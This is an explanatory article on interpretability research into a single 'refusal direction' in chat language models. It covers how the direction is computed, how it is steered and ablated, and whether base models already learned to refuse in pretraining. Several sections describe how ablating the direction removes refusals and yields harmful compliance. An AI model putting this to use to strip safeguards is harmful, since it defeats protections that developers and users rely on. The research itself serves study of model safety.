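# Do shared refusal directions show that refusal was learned in pretraining?

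## Base models, chat models and the direction that controls refusal

Refusal means a chat assistant declining a request, such as by replying "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" when a user asks for help with a phishing scam. Developers train assistants to do this. In 2024 researchers found that in many openly released models one vector, the *refusal direction*, largely controls this behaviour. Removing it from a model's internal activity made the model answer requests it had refused before, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests.

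Every chat assistant starts out as a *base model*, which only continues text. The assistant's refusal direction often resembles a direction in the base model, and many take this as a sign that the base model had already learned to refuse. The directions could also be similar just because the assistant is a modified copy of the base model. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how developers train the models and how researchers find and test a direction inside one.

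### From base model to chat model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Its weights, usually billions of numbers that start out random, determine those probabilities. During *pretraining*, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The result is the base model. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, who introduced the method described below in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), note that a base model given a question will often write another question instead of an answer. They also say that base models do not refuse harmful requests.

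Developers make a *chat model* by training the base model further, on much less data. They start with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which they collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict the responses. Some of the prompts ask for something harmful, and the good response to those is a refusal. The next stage is *preference training*, which uses comparisons between responses. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several responses to the same prompt. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these rankings, and then adjust the chat model so that its responses get high scores from the reward model. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they usually add a penalty that keeps the chat model close to a reference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a simpler alternative that trains the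 chat model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model.

Training aimed at refusal is a small part of the total training for Olmo 3, a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the base models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens of selected material ("midtraining") and a further 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text they can handle. Supervised fine-tuning for the Instruct version, the family's ordinary chat model, used 2,152,112 prompts, and DPO used 259,922. Safety datasets supplied 110,295 of the fine-tuning prompts (about 5%) and 26,671 of the DPO prompts (about 10%), and not every prompt in such datasets calls for a refusal.

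The training stages are also less distinct than their names suggest. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data in the midtraining mix to prepare the model for later training. If a base model trained this way shows some trace of refusal, the trace may come from text written for assistants rather than from ordinary web pages.

### The residual stream

These models are transformers, which means that they consist of a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama-3 8B, a model from Meta that appears often in this literature). At each token position the model keeps a vector, a list of *d* numbers, and passes it up through the stack. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this the *residual stream*. The vector begins as a code for the token itself. Each layer reads it, computes something from it, and adds the result back in:

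$$h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

The attention part of each layer brings in information from earlier positions in the text, while the MLP, a small neural network, works on one position at a time. Each layer adds its output to the vector, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Any difference that makes a reply open with "I cannot" rather than "Sure" must therefore be present in that final vector.

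The number of dimensions *d* ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. An *activation* is the vector that a particular input produces at a particular layer and position. Its individual entries have no built-in meaning because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole space and correspondingly rotating the matrices that read from it and write to it would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The axes that a model happens to use are its *basis*.

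### Finding a refusal direction

Researchers widely suspect that language models represent concepts as directions in this space, so that an activation lies further along some direction the more strongly the concept is present. Arditi and colleagues looked for such a direction for refusal by subtraction. They ran each chat model on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, recorded the activations at one layer and one token position, averaged each group, and took the difference:

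$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h(p) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h(p)$$

Here *h(p)* is the activation for prompt *p*. Averaging removes most of what is specific to single prompts and leaves what differs consistently between the two groups. The activations come from token positions after the user's text, in the fixed string of markers that ends the user's turn and starts the assistant's in a chat model's input format. By that point the model has processed the whole request and is about to answer.

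The formula compares two sets of requests without measuring whether the model refuses them, so the link to behaviour comes from a second step. Each combination of layer and position gives its own difference vector, which makes 5 × 32 = 160 candidates for Llama-3 8B Instruct. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on 32 further prompts of each kind and chose the one whose removal suppressed refusal best, subject to three conditions. Adding it had to induce refusal, removing it had to leave the model's output on harmless prompts nearly unchanged, and it had to come from the first 80% of the layers, so that it would not simply block the tokens that begin refusals. For Llama-3 8B Instruct, they chose the vector from layer 12, at the first marker after the instruction.

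The recipe is still in use, but researchers sometimes have to relax it. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) applies it to twelve chat models, made from three base models with four rounds of fine-tuning each. In five of the twelve, no combination of layer and position passed the filters, so the researchers had to drop the requirement about harmless prompts. "The refusal direction" of a model is therefore shorthand for the best candidate a particular search found.

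### Comparing, adding and removing

Once researchers have a direction they can do three things with it. They can compare it with another vector by *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite, regardless of their lengths. In a space with many dimensions, two random vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular. Their cosine similarity averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√*d* in *d* dimensions, or about 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3 8B. A cosine similarity of 0.3 is therefore far higher than chance would give, even though the vectors are more than 70 degrees apart.

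*Steering* means adding the direction to the activations while the model runs:

$$h' = h + a\,r$$

The number *a* sets the strength. Arditi and colleagues used *a* = 1, at every token position but only at the layer from which the direction came. *Ablation* means removing the part of the activation that lies along the direction. With $\hat r = r / \lVert r \rVert$, the same direction scaled to length 1:

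$$h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r$$

They ablated the direction at every layer and every position so that no later layer could write the component back. Steering tests whether the direction is enough to cause refusals, while ablation tests whether the model needs it to refuse.

A toy case with two dimensions shows the arithmetic. Suppose two harmful prompts give the activations (4, 5) and (6, 7), with mean (5, 6), and two harmless prompts give (1, 3) and (3, 1), with mean (2, 2). Then

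$$r = (5, 6) - (2, 2) = (3, 4), \qquad \lVert r \rVert = 5, \qquad \hat r = (0.6,\ 0.8)$$

Suppose a new harmful request has activation (5, 5). Its component along the direction is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, close to the harmful average of 7.8 and well above the harmless average of 2.8. Ablation subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose component along the direction is zero. Ablation also moves harmless activations, but not as far. The harmless activation (3, 1) has a component of 2.6, so ablation moves it by 2.6 rather than 7. Steering adds *r* to an activation instead. Adding it to (3, 1) gives (6, 5), with a component of 7.6, so along this direction the harmless request now looks like a harmful one.

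If a second model, run on the same four prompts, gives the direction (4, 3), its cosine with the first model's direction, (3, 4), is 24/25 = 0.96, so the two nearly coincide. A third model might give (−4, 3), whose cosine with (3, 4) is 0. But (−4, 3) is just (3, 4) rotated by 90 degrees, so the third model may separate harmful from harmless requests exactly as the first does and represent the result along different axes.

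### The result in thirteen chat models

Arditi and colleagues carried out both interventions on 13 openly released chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. They scored a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and used a separate classifier to judge whether it was safe. The second score matters because a reply can include an apology and still comply with the request, or be harmless without one.

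Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the direction sharply reduced refusals. In Llama-3 8B Instruct, the share of refusals fell from 95% to 1%, and the share of replies that the classifier judged safe fell from 97% to 15%. Steering with the direction raised refusals on 100 harmless requests, which the models normally answer. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, the steered Gemma 7B refused, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

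Ablation preserved most other abilities. Llama-3 8B Instruct scored 65.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, before ablation and 65.0% after. However, all 13 models did worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Some of its questions, such as those on conspiracies and stereotypes, are close to what a chat model might decline to discuss. These results are good evidence against the explanation that ablation stops refusals merely by damaging the model.

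The effect of removing the direction varied. On HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, Llama-2 7B with the direction removed gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests. That fell to 22.6% when the requests were preceded by the model's default system prompt, a standing instruction that spells out safety rules. Something in the model could therefore still prevent harmful answers without the direction.

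Later work also suggests that refusal involves more than the "single direction" of the paper's title. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found several independent directions that control refusal, and whole cones of such directions. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. In the model where they compared these directions, typical cosines were only 0.4 to 0.6, although steering along any of them raised refusal in much the same way. The term "refusal direction" describes the vector's effect, but Arditi and colleagues allow that the vector may represent something like "harm" or "danger".

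All these experiments used chat models, which had been through safety training and did refuse. Arditi and colleagues then asked whether that training creates the direction or uses something the base model already has. To test this, researchers can take the direction from a chat model and either look for it in the activations of its base model or add it there and read what the base model writes. If the direction does appear or work in the base model, what does that show about where the model learned to refuse?

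## The transfer results and the argument built on them

In early 2024, researchers commonly assumed that models learn to refuse during fine-tuning. In a footnote, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), the blog post in which Arditi and colleagues previewed their results, calls refusal "a behavior developed exclusively during fine-tuning, rather than pre-training". The footnote also mentions recent evidence that fine-tuning changes a model's weights very little and adjusts existing circuitry instead of building more. These two remarks are in tension, because if fine-tuning builds little, most of what produces refusal probably existed before it.

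### The chat model's direction in base activations

In the full paper, Arditi and colleagues tested this by running sets of 128 harmful and harmless instructions through four chat models and the base models behind them. They computed the cosine similarity between each activation at the last token position and the chat model's refusal direction. The base models' cosines were similar to the chat models', with harmful instructions scoring higher than harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues took this as a sign that fine-tuning had "repurposed" a representation that the base model already had.

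The test only reads the base model's activations, without adding or removing the direction, so it cannot show what a base model does with the direction. Arditi and colleagues hold that base models do not refuse, so they claim only that the base model has the direction without the behaviour, and that the direction must have had some other use before fine-tuning, such as marking text about harm.

### Steering and ablating base models

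Connor Kissane and three colleagues made the stronger claim in September 2024. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) credits them with finding that base models refuse some harmful requests and that a chat model's refusal direction works in its base model.

Kissane and colleagues studied three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and a chat model made from each. The chat model for LLaMA 1 was Vicuna 7B, which outside developers had fine-tuned on conversations between users and ChatGPT. The researchers computed a direction for each of the six models, using 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions.

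Because base models do not reliably answer bare questions, the researchers formatted each request as one turn in a conversation. Qwen's base model handled its chat model's format without trouble. Gemma's base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense until they changed the label for the reply's speaker from "model" to "assistant". For LLaMA 1, they kept Vicuna's labels for user and assistant but dropped its system prompt, which describes a helpful and polite assistant and might have influenced the base model's behaviour.

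Each model then replied to 100 harmful requests, and Kissane and colleagues counted the replies that opened with a stock refusal phrase. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests.

Steering raised the base models' refusal rate on harmful requests to more than 88%, and also made them refuse harmless requests. This worked with both the chat model's direction and the base model's own. However, because Kissane and colleagues could tune the steering strength, the refusal rate shows what the direction can do in a base model, which may be more than it does without steering.

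Ablation is more informative on that point. In the Qwen and Gemma base models, removing either direction almost eliminated refusals. Kissane and colleagues concluded that these base models already use the same refusal mechanism as their chat models and that fine-tuning reinforces it.

LLaMA 1 behaved differently. Kissane and colleagues included it because Meta collected its web text before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the model could hardly have copied its refusals from ChatGPT. The base model still refused about half of the harmful requests, but in short, blunt statements, where Vicuna gave long moral explanations. Steering with either model's direction produced more refusals, but with the base model's direction many were what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent refusals", in which the model says it doesn't understand the request or can't do it. Ablation barely changed the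 base model's refusal rate. In Vicuna, ablating its own direction stopped refusals, but ablating the base model's direction did not. Refusal in this base model may not depend on a single direction. The model is also weak and sometimes just repeats the instruction, so the difference might come from its lack of ability.

Researchers had already moved directions between base and chat models. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) reports taking vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, from the base version of Llama 2 7B and adding them to the chat version. The effects carried over, most strongly at layers 10 to 15, so successful transfer is not unique to refusal.

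### What the base models had read

Kissane and colleagues note that they studied only three base models, just one of which certainly predates ChatGPT. They also advise against relying on the exact refusal rates, because small changes to a prompt can greatly alter a base model's replies. They added another limitation after readers questioned whether these were really base models. Qwen's developers report mixing instruction data into the pretraining of Qwen2, as they had for earlier Qwen models, and using Qwen models to write some of the text. Gemma 2's developers filtered unsafe material out of the pretraining data, which may have left fewer examples of people complying with harmful requests. Neither practice explains why LLaMA 1 refuses, so the reader who had pressed the objection hardest withdrew it, while still thinking that such data could explain why newer base models refuse more fluently.

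### The argument step by step

Later work often treats it as settled that models learn refusal in pretraining. *MLLMEraser* (2025), a paper on getting image-and-text models to withhold selected knowledge, cites the study by Kissane and colleagues and describes safety training as encouraging a model to express its "intrinsic refusal tendencies". Its example is a refusal by the base version of Qwen2-VL-7B, a model from the family whose pretraining included instruction data.

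The reasoning from shared directions to this conclusion has three premises:

1. The direction that controls refusal in the chat model is also present in its base model.
2. If two models share a direction, they share the mechanism that the direction belongs to.
3. The base model has had no training except pretraining.

The conclusion is that the model learned to refuse in pretraining.

There is decent evidence that the chat model's refusal direction is present in the base model, though "present" can mean several things. The direction may separate harmful from harmless requests in the base model, cause refusals when added there, or closely match the direction that the same method finds in the base model. One of these can be true without the others. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* reports very low cosine similarities between the base and chat models' own directions in Llama-3.1-8B, and found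 that the base model's direction mostly fails in the chat model.

The premise about training is true by definition, but the doubts about pretraining data make it less useful. If a base model learned refusal from instruction data, as Olmo 3's midtraining would allow, it did learn refusal "in pretraining". But most readers will conclude that ordinary text teaches a model to refuse, which is a much more interesting claim.

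The argument depends mostly on inferring a shared mechanism from a shared direction. Refusing a harmful request takes at least two steps. Some layers must detect something in the request and write a component along the refusal direction, and later layers must turn that component into a reply such as "I cannot". The cosine test by Arditi and colleagues examines the first step, and steering examines the second. Passing both tests would not establish a shared mechanism, because the component that a base model writes for a harmful request may be too weak to produce a refusal, or the part of the vector that tracks harm may be different from the part that produces an apology. Ablation comes closest to testing the whole process, because it tests whether the refusals a model actually produces depend on the direction.

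There is good evidence that a model can recognise a harmful request without refusing it. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines 138 models made by fine-tuning chat models on harmless data. In 84 of them, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Simple classifiers trained to detect harmful requests from the original chat models' activations still worked, unchanged, on the fine-tuned models, even as refusal weakened. If a model can keep its representation of harm after losing the link to refusal, a base model could well have that representation before the link forms.

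### Three readings of the same results

On the *shared-coordinates reading*, transfer succeeds because the chat model is a modified copy of its base model and so uses the same basis. A vector that makes an apology more likely in the chat model should then do so in the base model too, even if the base model never produces that vector by itself. People who hold this reading can accept that the direction is present in both models, but they deny that this shows a shared mechanism. They conclude that transfer is no evidence either way about the stage of training at which the model learned to refuse.

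On the *inherited-ingredients reading*, pretraining supplies a representation of harm and the phrases of refusal, and fine-tuning connects them. The inference to a shared mechanism also fails on this reading, but for a different reason. The models share parts of the mechanism, but the connection between those parts is new.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, gave an early version of this account. They trained simple classifiers to tell malicious from normal prompts, using activations from the base and chat versions of models in five families. After the first few layers, the classifiers were more than 95% accurate, and they did about as well on base models as on chat models. When the researchers decoded the middle layers' activations into words, chat models produced words with a negative tone for malicious prompts and a positive tone for normal ones. Later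 layers turned these into the opening of a refusal or an answer. They found no such association in base models. They propose that pretraining teaches the ethical concepts and safety training ties them to a response. But a classifier can succeed by picking up on topic or wording, so high accuracy does not prove that the base model has a concept of harm.

The evidence on refusal phrases comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave base models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 judge the replies. The base version of Llama-2 7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of them, and the base version of Gemma 7B to 85.4%. When the researchers started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. So these base models could continue a refusal once it had begun, but they rarely began one.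 Qi and colleagues also compared base and chat models token by token on harmful answers. The models' predictions differed most over the first few tokens, where a reply becomes either a refusal or an answer.

The *pretrained-refusal reading* is that the base model already turns recognised harm into refusal, and fine-tuning only strengthens this. This reading is consistent with every premise of the argument, and Kissane and colleagues reached it for Qwen and Gemma.

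The readings lead to different expectations for some measurements and to the same expectation for others:

| Measurement | Shared coordinates | Inherited ingredients | Pretrained refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the base and chat directions | Well above chance, as for any concept that both models represent | High where the direction reflects harm, lower where fine-tuning has tied it to refusal | High, including at the layer and position that control refusal |
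| Steering the base model with the chat direction | More refusals, even in a base model that never refuses unaided | More refusals, because the base model knows the phrases | More refusals |
| Steering the base model with its own direction | No prediction, since no vector moves between models | Few refusals, perhaps more talk of danger | About as many refusals as with the chat direction |
| Ablating the direction in the base model | No prediction about the base model's own refusals | Little change | Most refusals disappear |

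Steering a base model with the chat model's direction is probably the most striking of these experiments, but it cannot decide between the three readings because it should succeed under all of them. High cosines do not help much either unless researchers also measure cosines for unrelated concepts. The last two rows are useful because they separate inherited ingredients from pretrained refusal. Neither row can count against the shared-coordinates reading, which concerns only what happens when a vector moves between models. Testing that reading requires models that do not share a basis.

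In the Qwen and Gemma base models, steering with the model's own direction worked and ablation removed the refusals, as the pretrained-refusal reading predicts. But these are the two models whose pretraining data is in doubt. LLaMA 1 fits the inherited-ingredients reading better on ablation, and arguably on steering too, since steering with its own direction often made it say it was incapable of the task. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are mixed. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* reports that steering the base model with its own direction raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%, while ablation only lowered refusals of harmful requests from 21% to 17%.

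Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, found that the base version of OLMo 2 1B, another model from the Allen Institute for AI, refused very little and that ablation had a negligible effect. The model had a working refusal direction by the end of supervised fine-tuning. These results count against any general claim that base models have a refusal mechanism. The ablation result is weak evidence about the direction's role, though, because the base model had few refusals to remove.

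### Counting refusals without any geometry

The finding that base models refuse does not depend on directions, because it can be tested by giving a base model harmful and harmless requests and counting its refusals. If the model refuses 48% of the harmful requests and 3% of the harmless ones, pretraining has connected something about harmful requests to refusal, at least for prompts in that format, even if the base and chat directions are perpendicular. Excellent transfer, in turn, would not show that a base model refuses, and Arditi and colleagues reported similar cosines in models they described as not refusing.

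Behavioural evidence has its own weakness, because the refusal rate depends heavily on the prompt. If the text that a base model is continuing looks like a conversation with an AI assistant, the model is likely to write what such an assistant would write, and assistants often decline harmful requests. Kissane and colleagues also tested Pythia 12B, whose pretraining data (a public collection called the Pile) predates ChatGPT too. With plain labels for user and assistant, Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests. When they added Vicuna's system prompt, it refused all of them, although many of these were incompetent refusals.

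The opening of the reply matters as much. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), researchers started an Olmo base model's replies with a few chosen tokens. An apologetic opening made the model refuse both safe and unsafe requests, including a question about how to stop a Python process. With "Okay" after a blank line, it refused more selectively, much as the chat versions do, and gave harmful responses to 0.2% of unsafe requests. With "Okay" but no blank line, the figure was 42.4%. Because a line break can change the results this much, it is hard to speak of a single refusal rate for a base model.

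Studies also measure different things. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that 39.0% of the Olmo 3 7B base model's answers were unsafe on SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests, compared with 3.9% for the final Instruct model. The base model did not necessarily refuse the other 61%, because an off-topic reply also counts as safe. Counting stock phrases misses refusals in unusual words and treats "I'm sorry, I don't know how" the same as a refusal on principle. A member of the team suggested that base models refuse so often because sentences like that are very common online.

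That might explain the wording of LLaMA 1's refusals, but a general habit of pleading ignorance would also lead it to refuse harmless requests. Refusals of harmless requests averaged 3% across the three base models, so LLaMA 1 refused at most about 10% of them, compared with roughly half of the harmful ones. Its refusals are therefore the study's best behavioural evidence that text from before ChatGPT can teach a model to refuse selectively, but they are also the ones that ablating the direction failed to remove.

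## Why fine-tuning leaves a model's internal coordinates in place

The shared-coordinates reading assumes that a chat model keeps its base model's basis. If so, any fine-tuned model should keep it too, including one that never learns to refuse. We need to explain why fine-tuning would preserve the basis, because a transformer can compute exactly the same function in an enormous number of bases.

### One function, many bases

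Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved this as a step towards compressing models. Choose any rotation *R* of the residual stream, meaning a matrix that preserves lengths and angles (reflections count too). Its transpose, *R*ᵀ, undoes it. Then make a second model by changing every matrix that touches the stream:

- Each token's starting vector *e* becomes *Re*.
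- Each matrix *W*<sub>in</sub> that reads from the stream becomes *W*<sub>in</sub>*R*ᵀ.
- Each matrix *W*<sub>out</sub> that writes to the stream becomes *RW*<sub>out</sub>.
- The output matrix *U*, which turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token, becomes *UR*ᵀ.

Wherever the first model has the vector *h*, the second has *Rh*. An attention or MLP block in the second model reads $W_{\text{in}}R^\top R h = W_{\text{in}}h$, the same input as before, so it computes the same internal result *z*. It then writes $R W_{\text{out}} z$, and the stream becomes

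$$Rh + R W_{\text{out}} z = R\,(h + W_{\text{out}} z)$$

which is the first model's new vector, rotated. The same thing happens at every layer, and at the end the output matrix undoes the rotation, since $U R^\top R h = U h$. The two models give every possible next token the same probability after any text.

Suppose a block reads a two-dimensional stream with the row (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (5, 5) gives 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Rotating both the row and the activation by 90 degrees gives (−0.8, 0.6) and (−5, 5), whose dot product is still 4 + 3 = 7.

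Normalisation complicates this slightly. Before a block reads the stream, the model rescales the vector to a standard length. Many recent models do this with an operation called RMSNorm. Rotation does not change a vector's length, so the order of rotating and rescaling does not matter. But RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number, called a gain, and a rotation would mix coordinates that have different gains. Folding the gains into the reading matrices beforehand solves this without changing what the model computes. Ashkboos and colleagues do the same for LayerNorm, an older operation that also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *KroQuant* (2026) reports a numerical check with a random rotation in 64 dimensions. Swapping the order of rotation and normalisation changed RMSNorm's result by at most about two millionths, but changed the result of LayerNorm, with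 nothing folded in, by up to 0.92.

The refusal direction rotates along with everything else. If the first model's direction is *r*, the second model's is *Rr*, and adding *Rr* to the second model has exactly the same effect as adding *r* to the first. The two models refuse by the same mechanism, but for a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, *r* and *Rr* are nearly perpendicular, like (3, 4) and (−4, 3) in the earlier example. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, tested a special case by shuffling the coordinates of TinyLlama 1.1B and flipping the signs of some. Steering vectors for sentiment, sycophancy and refusal kept their effects when shuffled and flipped in the same way, with an average error below 0.00003.

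### Why fine-tuning has no reason to leave

Chance plays a large part in which of these bases pretraining ends up in. The training loss depends only on the model's predictions, so it is the same for every rotated copy. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) found that small models from separate pretraining runs differ by what looks like a random rotation.

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so it also starts in that model's basis. Rotating all the matrices together would leave the loss unchanged, so the loss has no slope in those directions. Plain gradient descent therefore changes the weights in directions that improve the predictions rather than rotating the basis.

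The gradient also ties these changes to activations that the model already produces. For a matrix that reads the stream, the gradient is a sum of terms $\delta a^\top$, one per token, where *a* is the activation the matrix reads and *δ* is the error signal coming back from the output. *The Geometry of Learning* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) makes 14 comparisons between base models and their fine-tuned versions. In the matrices that determine which earlier tokens each position attends to, the share of the weight change along the 50 main directions of the activations was, on average, about twice what chance would give. This is a mild tendency, since twice chance is only 2.4% of the change (by squared size) in a model with 4,096 dimensions. The paper found the same tendency in a small model when training continued on ordinary text, so it is not specific to learning to refuse.

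Some axes are special in real models. Unless the gains are folded in, most rotations change the model. The optimiser Adam also makes the axes matter, because it scales each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's own gradients. A LessWrong post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains this with an experiment in which someone rotates a network's parameters, trains it and rotates it back. Plain gradient descent gives the same model as training without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained transformers that began as the same function and differed only by rotations inside their attention heads. With Adam, the models diverged at the first step. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated why individual coordinates of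 the stream are not arbitrary in practice. They ruled out layer normalisation and limited numerical precision, and tentatively identified Adam as the cause.

The argument holds despite these preferences. Sweeney proves that an RMSNorm model with its gains in place computes the same function when its coordinates swap places and flip signs, and Singh shows that the same changes don't affect Adam. A stream with 4,096 dimensions therefore still has $2^{4096} \times 4096!$ equivalent bases.

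Long training can still move a model far from its original basis, even when nothing in the training favors a new one. McCann compared the third layer of Pythia 70M after 3,000 pretraining steps with the same layer after 143,000. A dictionary of directions that described the activations well at one point failed at the other until McCann applied a rotation. This rotation was about half as large as the one between separate training runs. Whether a chat model still uses its base model's basis therefore depends on how far fine-tuning moves it.

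### How far the weights move

A common measure of how much training changes a model is the size of the change in the weights divided by the size of the weights, ‖Δ*W*‖/‖*W*‖. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) reports it for successive training stages of several open models. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) reports it for 13 pairs of released models, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports it for reinforcement learning on a model with 14 billion weights.

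| Training | Models | Change relative to the weights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late stretches of pretraining | Olmo 3 7B | 37–38% | Shiromani |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Olmo 3 7B | 15–16% | Shiromani |
| Supervised fine-tuning | OLMo 2 1B | 9.8% | Altaf |
| All training from base to chat model | Seven SmolLM2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 pairs | 1–13% | Altaf |
| DPO | OLMo 2 1B | 0.085% | Shiromani |
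| Reinforcement learning from the base model | Olmo 3 7B | 0.06–0.15% | Shiromani |
| Reinforcement learning | A 14B model | about 0.11% | *What Broke & Why* |
| Long specialist training in code or maths | Three Qwen2.5 models | about as large as the weights | Altaf |

DPO and reinforcement learning move the weights roughly a hundred times less than supervised fine-tuning. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports the same ordering for two Qwen2.5 models. Shiromani's abstract says post-training as a whole changes the weights by about a thousandth, but that figure leaves out supervised fine-tuning, when models usually see their first examples of refusal. Even a change of 10% is modest, though. The cosine similarity between base and chat weights was at least 0.99 in all seven of Altaf's model pairs.

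*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning typically leaves 70% or more of the weights exactly as they were, while supervised fine-tuning often leaves only 5–15%. Many of these weights may appear unchanged because of rounding, since developers usually store weights in a 16-bit format that cannot record very small changes. Shiromani repeated the DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B at higher precision and then rounded the result to 16 bits. About 47.9% of the weights were identical to their starting values, the same share as in the released model.

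Sweeney tested more directly whether the coordinates stay in place, by matching each coordinate of one model to the coordinate of another whose activations correlated with it best. Between base models and the chat models made from them, every coordinate matched itself. Between Qwen2.5 1.5B and its maths version, 96.2% did, even though this is one of the specialist pairs in which the change in weights was about as large as the weights themselves. So the coordinates can survive a large change in weights. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, found that a dictionary of directions trained on the base version of Qwen3 1.7B described the activations of its fine-tuned versions equally well. However, their supervised fine-tuning was very light, at 29 steps on 0.37% of the parameters.

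Researchers need to check that one model descends from the other. Altaf found that the released supervised fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B has a cosine of 0.00 with the weights of the main released base model, so the two did not start from the same random initialization. Its likely parent, with a cosine of 0.995, is a checkpoint that the Allen Institute published separately. Looking for the fine-tuned model's refusal direction in the main base model would mean comparing vectors in different coordinate systems.

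### How a small change alters behaviour

A tiny change to each weight can have a large effect if the changes all shift the output in the same direction. Suppose a row of 4,096 weights is multiplied by an activation with 4,096 entries, and every weight and entry is either 1 or −1 at random. The products mostly cancel, leaving a typical result of about √4096 = 64. If every weight then changes by 0.01, with the sign chosen to raise the result, the result rises by 0.01 × 4,096 ≈ 41, which is comparable to the original 64. If the signs were random, the same changes would typically shift the result by only about 0.64.

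Shiromani measured this effect in real models by calculating how much each update would shift the model's next-token probabilities, compared with random changes of the same size. The shift was measured in KL divergence, which describes how much two sets of probabilities differ. Late pretraining had about the same effect as a random change. Supervised fine-tuning had about 5 times the effect of a random change, reinforcement learning roughly 400 to 1,500 times, and DPO roughly 400 to 23,000 times. For OLMo 2 1B's DPO stage, randomising the signs of the changes while keeping their sizes and places reduced the effect about a thousandfold.

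We can't tell much about what an update does from its size. When Altaf gave the base version of Qwen3 0.6B random changes as large as its real post-training update, the model's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. The real update produced a working chat model that scored 64.5%.

A small change can also switch a model between complying and refusing, because refusal depends so much on the first few tokens of the reply. If a model is choosing only between "Sure" and "I", and the score for "I" is lower by 1, it picks "I" about 27% of the time. Raising that score by 2 increases this to 73%, and the rest of the reply tends to follow from the opening. Small weight changes therefore don't prove that the base model already had the refusal mechanism, since connecting a representation of harm to an existing apology might take very little change.

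### What the cosine can detect

When two models share a basis, the chat model's direction is the base model's plus whatever fine-tuning added:

$$r_{\text{chat}} = r_{\text{base}} + D$$

Suppose *D* is perpendicular to the base direction, so that fine-tuning has added something entirely new. If *k* is the length of *D* divided by the length of *r*<sub>base</sub>, then

$$\cos(r_{\text{base}}, r_{\text{chat}}) = \frac{\lVert r_{\text{base}} \rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert r_{\text{base}} \rVert^2 + \lVert D \rVert^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + k^2}}$$

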